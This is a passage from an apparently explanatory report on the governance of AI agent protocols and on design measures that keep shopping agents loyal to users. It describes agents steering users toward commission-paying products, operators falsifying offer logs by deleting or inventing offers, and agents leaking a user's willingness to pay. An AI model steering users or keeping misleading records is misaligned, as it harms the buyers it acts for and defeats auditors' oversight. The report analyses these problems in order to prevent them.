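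The last argument is the freedom to leave. MCP's licence lets anyone copy the specification, change it and publish a competing version, called a fork. A group that disliked the maintainers' decision could add the commission field to its own copy within a day. But very few tool servers would support the copy, and the first companies to adopt it would face the same losses as companies that move alone to a better protocol. Bucknall and colleagues add that many companies that could afford to back a competitor already support MCP through AAIF. Leaving is more realistic in shopping, where shops and agents have not yet settled on one protocol, though shoppers themselves can't fork a protocol in either case.

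Only AAIF's startup period has an end date. The Platinum cap, the veto over MCP's specification and the lifetime appointments have none. This weakens another defence of strong control, which is that it is temporary and will loosen once MCP has matured.

Xiong and colleagues judge AAIF more favourably. They see it as a neutral setting that keeps agents from splitting into incompatible systems, each controlled by one company. Seven of the eight authors work for Microsoft, a Platinum member, but users do gain when any agent can reach any shop. However, all eight Platinum members can agree on how agents connect without agreeing to disclose what they earn.

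### Rules that put users first

Two internet standards bodies have written down whose interests should win in a conflict. Mark Nottingham wrote one of these statements, RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users* (2020), for the Internet Architecture Board, the IETF's senior technical body. It holds that IETF decisions should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. It also warns against treating a larger or faster internet as a success in itself.

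The W3C's priority of constituencies, a ranking that goes back to design principles for HTML from 2007, puts users' needs first, then those of people who write web pages, browser makers and specification writers, with theoretical neatness last. Applied to agents, the same order would put the user first, then the shop, the operator and the people who write the protocol.

RFC 8890 recommends that engineers consult the people a standard will affect, since most of them will never attend an IETF meeting. It also recommends designing a role for software that stands between the user and a service. Its main example is the web browser, which shows a page without giving the website free access to the computer. Several companies make browsers, and users can switch between them fairly easily. The counterexample is household devices that work only with the manufacturer's closed software. An AI agent that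 runs on its operator's servers and keeps its memory there is more like these devices than like a browser.

Neither rule binds companies. In January 2023, the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web features against the consortium's principles, asked Google not to go ahead with Topics, the function that passed users' interests to advertisers. Google released it in Chrome that summer anyway. The IETF's statement is similarly advice to engineers, who can disagree about what users want. But such a rule changes what people have to argue about. If the W3C's ranking had applied when UCP's council added a field for referral codes, a member could have asked why the shop, but not the buyer, would learn who had earned credit for the sale. Under UCP's process, the discussion was about which format best suited advertising codes.

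None of the agent protocols in the table appears to have adopted an equivalent rule. According to Bucknall and colleagues, AAIF's charter has no section on values and no conflict-of-interest policy. UCP's council promises to meet the needs of "businesses, platforms, developers and consumers", probably not listed in order of priority. MCP requires agents' software to obtain the user's consent in some situations, but its governance rules don't cover what maintainers should do when a user's interest conflicts with an operator's.

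The W3C has already gone further for browsers. Its *Privacy Principles* (2025) describe a duty of loyalty, under which software that acts for a person should put that person ahead of the company that made it. The same duty would bar a shopping agent from buying the $149 shoes for the commission. The W3C can't impose this duty on shopping agents, because it controls none of the shopping protocols.

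### Public bodies and formal standards

NIST started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, partly to "cement U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". The initiative has produced a concept paper on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act, and has asked for comments on agent security. Both subjects matter for loyalty, because an auditor has to know which agent made a purchase, but neither the paper nor the request for comments covers commissions.

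The IETF has a working group for Web Bot Auth, the signatures that let a shop recognise an agent. The W3C hosts community groups on agents. Anyone can join them for free, but they can't issue official W3C standards. One of them, on agent memory, circulated a draft charter in June. W3C's *For review* describes plans for use cases, compatibility profiles and tests, all based on a memory protocol that the group does not control.

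Formal international bodies are slower. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has begun work on standards for agents. The International Organization for Standardization has a committee on AI in general. In China, the government-backed Academy of Information and Communications Technology is also developing standards for agents. Chinese companies also take part in efforts outside China. Huawei and Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, joined AAIF as Gold members this year.

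In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act, and have missed their original deadline of April 2025. Once the European Commission formally lists a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement of the Act. The standards cover risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, among other things. They mainly concern systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for hiring or credit decisions, so a shopping agent would normally fall outside them.

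European law gives consumers a formal role in writing standards, which none of the companies' protocols does. It requires the standards bodies to help consumer organisations take part, and the EU helps fund one of them, ANEC, to do so. ANEC can join the technical committees and comment on drafts, but only the national standards bodies can vote.

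## Design choices that could keep agents loyal to users

A consumer organisation that joins a standards committee needs a concrete change to propose. The six main candidates are a field for payments from sellers, a log of the offers an agent considered, mandates that state a goal, a consent screen that the operator doesn't run, limits on what companies may do with data, and memory that users can take to another agent. Assessing each one means working out what it would change in the protocol, which kind of steering that would stop, who would have to adopt it and why they would, and whether anything similar worked for cookies, search or app stores.

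### A field for payments from sellers

When a shop returns the cart at checkout, it could also state what it pays the operator. For pair C, the $149 running shoes with a 10% commission, the extra record might look like this:

```json
{
  "seller_payment": {
    "payer": "shop-c.example",
    "recipient": "agent.example",
    "basis": "commission",
    "amount": 1490,
    "currency": "USD"
  }
}
```

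The amount is in cents. For pair A, which costs $99 and earns the operator nothing, the shop would send `"amount": 0`. An explicit zero is useful because a missing field could mean either that there was no payment or that nobody filled it in. The `basis` line would also need values for other arrangements, such as an affiliate link or an operator selling its own goods.

A field showing what the seller pays the agent's operator would be a small technical addition. AP2 has shops sign the final checkout but leaves its contents to other protocols, so the field could go inside the signed text, and the shop could not deny it later. UCP already has notices that an agent's software must display, and one of them could read "The seller pays your agent's operator $14.90".

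The field would end secret commissions on individual sales, but the user still would not learn about the $50 they could have saved. It would be more useful to an auditor, who could check whether an agent's choices change when the commissions do.

An operator could get around the field by changing how it earns the money. Shop C could stop paying per sale and instead give the operator $15,000 a month for "marketing support", and the field would truthfully show zero. To prevent this, the definition would have to cover all payments between the two companies over a period, including payments to sister companies.

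UCP activates an extension only if both the shop and the agent's software declare support for it. An operator that earns commissions could therefore switch the field off for all its users by not declaring support. Operators funded by subscriptions have a reason to support it, since reporting zero commissions would help them attract users. Shops that pay no commission and lose sales to those that do also have a reason to support it. Other operators and shops would probably do so only if legally ordered to. The history of P3P and Global Privacy Control suggests that companies need to be legally required to fill in the field, and that someone needs to check the entries against their accounts.

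### A log of the offers considered

An offer log would also include what the agent rejected. For the three pairs of shoes, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "stated_by_user": ["running shoes", "size 9", "up to 150 USD"],
  "inferred_by_agent": [],
  "shops_searched": ["shop-a", "shop-b", "shop-c"],
  "offers": [
    { "id": "pair-a", "total": 9900,  "seller_payment": 0 },
    { "id": "pair-b", "total": 12000, "seller_payment": 240 },
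    { "id": "pair-c", "total": 14900, "seller_payment": 1490 }
  ],
  "chosen": "pair-c",
  "reason": "best match"
}
```

The first two lines separate what users told the agent from what the agent inferred, as *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) recommends. Otherwise an operator could record "prefers premium brands" as if the user had said so.

An auditor with logs from many purchases could compare the agent's choices with those expected by chance. An agent that picked at random among three equally suitable products would choose the one with the highest commission in about 333 of 1,000 purchases, give or take 30. Even 400 would be hard to explain by chance, though the auditor would still have to rule out other causes.

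*Brain API* (2026), which presents a system for controlling agents, compared two kinds of record using six questions that auditors ask. An ordinary log of one proposal and one verdict was enough to answer two of them. A record that included the rejected alternatives was enough to answer all six and to reconstruct the system's choice in all ten decisions tested. AP2's mandates and receipts resemble the ordinary log, because they record one order and whether the other companies accepted it. The test was small, though, and the system always took the highest-ranked option that passed its rules, so its choices were easier to retrace than a language model's would be.

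The main weakness of an offer log is that the operator writes it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with two possible worlds in which an agent's log is identical, although in one of them the agent did something forbidden and left it out. Only a record that someone else keeps can tell the two apart. An operator that wanted to sell pair C could cheat in several ways:

| What the operator does | What the log contains | What could expose it |
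|---|---|---|
| Deletes pair A after finding it | Pairs B and C | Shop A's own record of its offer |
| Never searches shop A | Pairs B and C, with shop A missing from the search list | Testers who send the same request to other agents |
| Adds invented offers at $149.50 so that pair C looks cheaper | All three pairs and the invented ones | The missing shop signatures |
| Rejects pair A for a made-up reason | All three pairs | Many similar purchases with different commissions |
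| Asks a question that leads the user away from pair A | All three pairs and a genuine answer that favours pair C | The whole conversation |

The last method is the one that Li tested with headphones, and an offer log alone would miss it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log rejected plans and let users inspect what the agent did for them. Operators that earn money from sellers have little reason to do this voluntarily. Employers that buy agents for their staff have more reason to demand it, because they pay when an agent books an overpriced flight. Legislators could also extend the AI AGENT Act's record-keeping duty, which covers actions, to include rejected offers.

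Ad blocking suggests that the user should be able to choose the auditor. Volunteers could maintain good filter lists because they didn't need permission to identify ad servers.

### Mandates that state a goal

The constraints in AP2's *Payment Mandate* and AP2's *Checkout Mandate* are all limits, so a user can forbid the agent to spend more than $150 but can't tell it to spend as little as possible. A constraint with a goal might look like this:

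```json
{
  "type": "example.lowest_total",
  "max_above_cheapest": 500,
  "currency": "USD"
}
```

The agent could then pay up to $5 more than the cheapest acceptable offer. Pair A costs $99, so the limit would be $104, which would rule out pairs B and C.

The shop selling pair C can't check this constraint without its competitors' prices, but the user's wallet could. The agent would give the wallet signed totals from all three shops, and the wallet would release the money only if the chosen total was close enough to the lowest. The wallet would not need the product names.

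An operator could still cheat by leaving pairs A and B off the list of acceptable shoes. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) suggests rules that could help, such as a maximum markup over a benchmark price. If the benchmark came from an independent price comparison, pair C would exceed the maximum markup even if it were the only pair on the list.

A goal such as the lowest total price suits products that are identical or nearly so. An agent that buys the cheapest shoes may get ones that wear out in a month, and no single number captures what someone wants from a hotel. The total would also have to include delivery and, ideally, the cost of a return.

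Tests of loyalty that check only the user's limits have a similar gap. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which evaluates agents that bargain for people, defines a breach of loyalty as accepting terms worse than the user's limit. An agent that bought pair C at $149 would pass, but the benchmark separately reports how good a deal the agent got.

Wallet makers would have to adopt the new constraint first. Users can easily understand a promise of "never more than $5 above the cheapest", and a wallet could enforce it by withholding the money, much as Safari could block cookies without help from websites. Early users would have to tolerate interruptions whenever a shop or wallet could not resolve the constraint.

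### A consent screen that the operator doesn't run

AP2 lets the operator show a mandate in its own app and sign it for the user. A stricter version could require the mandate to be shown in a separate wallet or browser whenever the operator earns money from sellers.

The operator could then no longer hide its commission in small print or record an approval that the user never gave. But a separate screen would still show pair C at $149, just as the operator's own screen would. It could add a line such as "Cheapest suitable offer: $99" only if it received the offer log.

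Shops and banks would gain proof of consent from someone other than the operator. The FIDO Alliance already works on proof of authorisation, so it is the natural place for such a rule. Independence would be harder to define, because Google makes an agent, a browser and a wallet, and moving the screen from one to another would achieve little.

Phone permissions worked because apps could not get around them. The separate screen would work the same way only if the agent could not pay without it.

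### Limits on what companies may do with data

None of these changes would stop a shop from using a delivery address for advertising. For that, the agent would have to send the permitted purposes along with the data. A standard for agreeing on such purposes already exists. IEEE (2026), the engineers' association, published IEEE 7012 in January, and its scope includes AI agents. The standard is nicknamed MyTerms because the user, instead of the company, proposes the terms:

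1. The user picks an agreement from a short public list that a neutral non-profit keeps.
2. The user's agent proposes it before any data changes hands.
3. The company accepts, offers one alternative from the same list, or refuses.
4. If they agree, both sides sign and keep identical copies. If not, the user's agent records the refusal.

The strictest sample agreement, SD-BASE, lets the company use data only to deliver the service. SD-BASE-AT also permits the company's own analytics and tracking, and SD-BASE-ATP adds profiling. As IEEE explains, the company has to state its best offer at once. If a shoe buyer prefers SD-BASE but would settle for SD-BASE-AT, a shop that answers with SD-BASE-AT gets the agreement. A shop that asks for SD-BASE-ATP gets no agreement and can't try again.

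The standard also requires the user's agent to be "responsible exclusively to that person". An agent that takes commissions from shop C would probably not qualify, but the standard is voluntary.

MyTerms has two limitations as a protection against steering. The contract binds only the user and one company, so if that company breaks it and sells the user's address, the buyer isn't bound. The limits would apply to later recipients only if each of them accepted the terms too. An agent can also reveal information that no data field contains. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) found that an agent's shopping behaviour indicated how much its user was willing to pay, even when its instructions contained no dollar amount. This persisted after the researchers removed all identity cues from the transcript. A privacy instruction can't fully prevent this disclosure, because the behaviour that reveals the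 information also makes the agent helpful.

Adoption is at an early stage. MyData (2026), a network that campaigns for people's control over their data, announced that the first personal agents would reach the market in the last quarter of 2026. Curtis (2026) proposed technical rules for the negotiation in *MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)*, a draft that expires on 21 November.

Doc Searls, who chaired the IEEE working group, argues on ProjectVRM (2026) that companies that agree to MyTerms would face less legal risk and gain more loyal customers and better information about what people want to buy. These benefits are plausible for a small shop that wants to stand out, but a popular one can refuse. Unlike Do Not Track, MyTerms produces a contract that a user could enforce, but only against companies that sign it.

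Article 88b of the EU's Digital Omnibus, a proposal to make websites respect machine-readable choices, could provide a legal push. The advertising industry's main lobby wants to delete the article, according to ProjectVRM, and MyData warned in August that it might not move forward.

### Portable memory and a free choice of agent

A user who suspects an agent of steering them can switch to another, provided their data can move with them. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) want governments to examine from the outset how existing data portability rules could apply to agents.

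The technical change would be a common export format for sizes, budgets, standing instructions and past purchases. It should also mark which entries the user stated and which the agent inferred. If an agent has bought from shop C for two years because of the commission, its memory might contain "prefers shop C". A loyal new agent that trusted this entry would keep steering the user to shop C, even without a commission.

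Portable memory makes losing customers a more credible threat, though it doesn't stop any particular kind of steering. New operators would gladly import memories, but large ones have little reason to export them. MCP spread among rivals because it gave each of them access to more tools, whereas an export format helps a company's customers leave, so getting large operators to adopt one would probably take a law. An operator could still technically comply by exporting trivial details, such as shoe size, and keeping everything useful.

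Even then, many people would keep the agent they have, as most Edge users keep Bing, especially if they can't see what it overpaid.

### A duty of loyalty

Protocol changes can make steering visible without making it illegal. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that US law impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and operate agents, with at least four obligations:

1. **Disclosure:** They should disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
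2. **No harmful steering:** They must not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
3. **Limited use of data:** They should use data from a task only for that task, unless the user gives informed consent to more.
4. **Approval:** They should get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

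For the shoes, the first obligation would require the operator to disclose the $14.90, and the second would normally forbid it from choosing pair C over pair A. The meaning of "materially" is less clear for a $5 overpayment, though a million such overpayments would cost users $5 million.

A duty of loyalty would fall on companies because software has no legal personhood and no money to pay damages. Existing agency law, which covers people who act for others, offers a model but would probably not apply automatically. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that a company's secret instructions could conflict with the user's and breach the loyalty that a human agent owes. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) suggests that a company with a conflict of interest should disclose it, eliminate it or decline to serve the user. Of these, only eliminating the conflict gives the user a loyal agent, and for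 a shopping agent that would mean giving up commissions.

Detecting breaches is the biggest difficulty. Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that users can't see most breaches and would typically lose little from each, so private lawsuits would not be enough. They also want companies to report incidents to the FTC, including financial damage and major departures from users' instructions. These reports would help with deleted emails, but a company is unlikely to report steering that it considers good business, so regulators would need logs of offers to find it.

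The duty is deliberately narrow. It would apply only within the delegated task, following a 1974 US pension law that makes companies responsible only for certain functions. It would start in regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance. This is sensible because a biased choice of loan can do more harm than a biased choice of shoes, but it would leave shopping agents uncovered at first.

The last objection is that companies also have duties to their shareholders. According to the brief, duties to patients and clients in healthcare and finance coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. That makes the legal conflict manageable, but an operator that gives up commissions on its own still loses income that its rivals keep. A law would make all operators give up commissions at once, much as the US government required HTTPS on federal websites.

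### Agents that don't depend on platforms

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that the large platforms will build loyal agents. They propose "agent advocates", which users would control and run on their own computers or in an encrypted private cloud. Independent bodies would certify these agents, and clearinghouses like those for card payments would watch for fraud and collusion between agents. Regulators would stop platforms from blocking the advocates.

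Democratic governments would fund the most expensive parts, openly available AI models and affordable computing power, and small companies would build agents with them. Kapoor and colleagues don't want to rely on OpenAI or Anthropic for the models, because a company can change its strategy. Companies that release open models may also forbid uses that take revenue from their own platforms.

The simplest way to cover each agent's running costs is a subscription. At $4 a month, it would cost $48 a year, slightly less than the user lost on one pair of shoes. But it is hard to persuade people to pay for savings they can't see, and the experience of Neeva and Kagi suggests that only a minority would. Employers and consumer organisations could pay for their staff or members instead. Money from platforms is riskier because an agent's developer could come to depend on it, as Mozilla has long depended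 on payments from Google while making an independent browser.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that a company could launch a loyal agent and later make it less loyal, since it faces the same temptations as everyone else. A company charter that bans income from sellers would reduce this risk. They also admit that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed. Nobody, they add, has fully solved the technical problem of making an agent follow its user's wishes, so even an honest, independent agent can make mistakes such as buying the wrong size.

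### What these changes would cost

A complete offer log is a detailed record of someone's life, including the pregnancy tests and debt advice they looked at but didn't buy. It could stay on the user's device, with the operator keeping only a hash to show later that nobody had altered it. The user would then decide whether to give an auditor access. But checking the log also requires the shops' records. *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem how several parties could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the complete record.

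Signing offers takes little computing power, but a small shop would need someone to maintain the software and protect the keys. Shopify and similar platforms could do this once for all their merchants. Small operators would have more trouble paying for audits, so a law could require the payment field from everyone and regular audits only from large companies. MyTerms would also add work, because each company has to publish the terms it accepts and answer proposals automatically.

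More consent screens could also lead people to stop reading them. A better default would interrupt the user only when it matters, such as when the agent wants to pay over $5 more than the cheapest suitable offer. Pairs B and C would trigger a prompt, but pair A would not. IEEE's standard takes a similar approach to privacy, with a few settings that start at their most restrictive.

### What is cheap now and costly later

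Most of these choices will become more expensive as companies build software and earn revenue around the current designs.

| Choice | Who has to act | Why it is cheap now | Why it would cost more later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment field | Shops and operators | It needs only a short optional extension | Operators will have commissions to defend |
| Signed offers and offer log | Shops and operators | Few shops use the new shopping protocols | Every connected shop would have to update its software |
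| Goals in mandates | Wallets and AP2's editors | AP2 is at version 0.2 and accepts new constraints | Older wallets may not understand them |
| Separate consent screen | Wallets, browsers and banks | AP2 already supports it | Users will be used to approving purchases in the operator's app |
| Limits on data use | Every company that receives data | IEEE has published a standard with sample terms | Companies will have built products on the data |
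| Portable memory | Operators | Most agents know little about their users | Each operator will have its own format and more customers to lose |

The payment field and the signed offers should come first because they supply what the other measures rely on: signed prices to compare when pursuing a goal, information to show on a separate screen, and evidence for a court. Both can start as optional extensions.

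In June, Kang and Diponegoro estimated that the gaps they had found in agent protocols could narrow significantly within 6–12 months, and said that time was running out to propose better designs before de facto standards emerge. Their estimate is rough and concerns how groups of agents make decisions, but shopping protocols are changing at least as fast.

A duty of loyalty and public funding for independent agents depend less on timing. Independent agents will still need money for computing power years from now, and legislators can impose a duty on operators then too, although they will face more opposition. But if shops and operators don't record the offers made in 2027, no later law can recover them.
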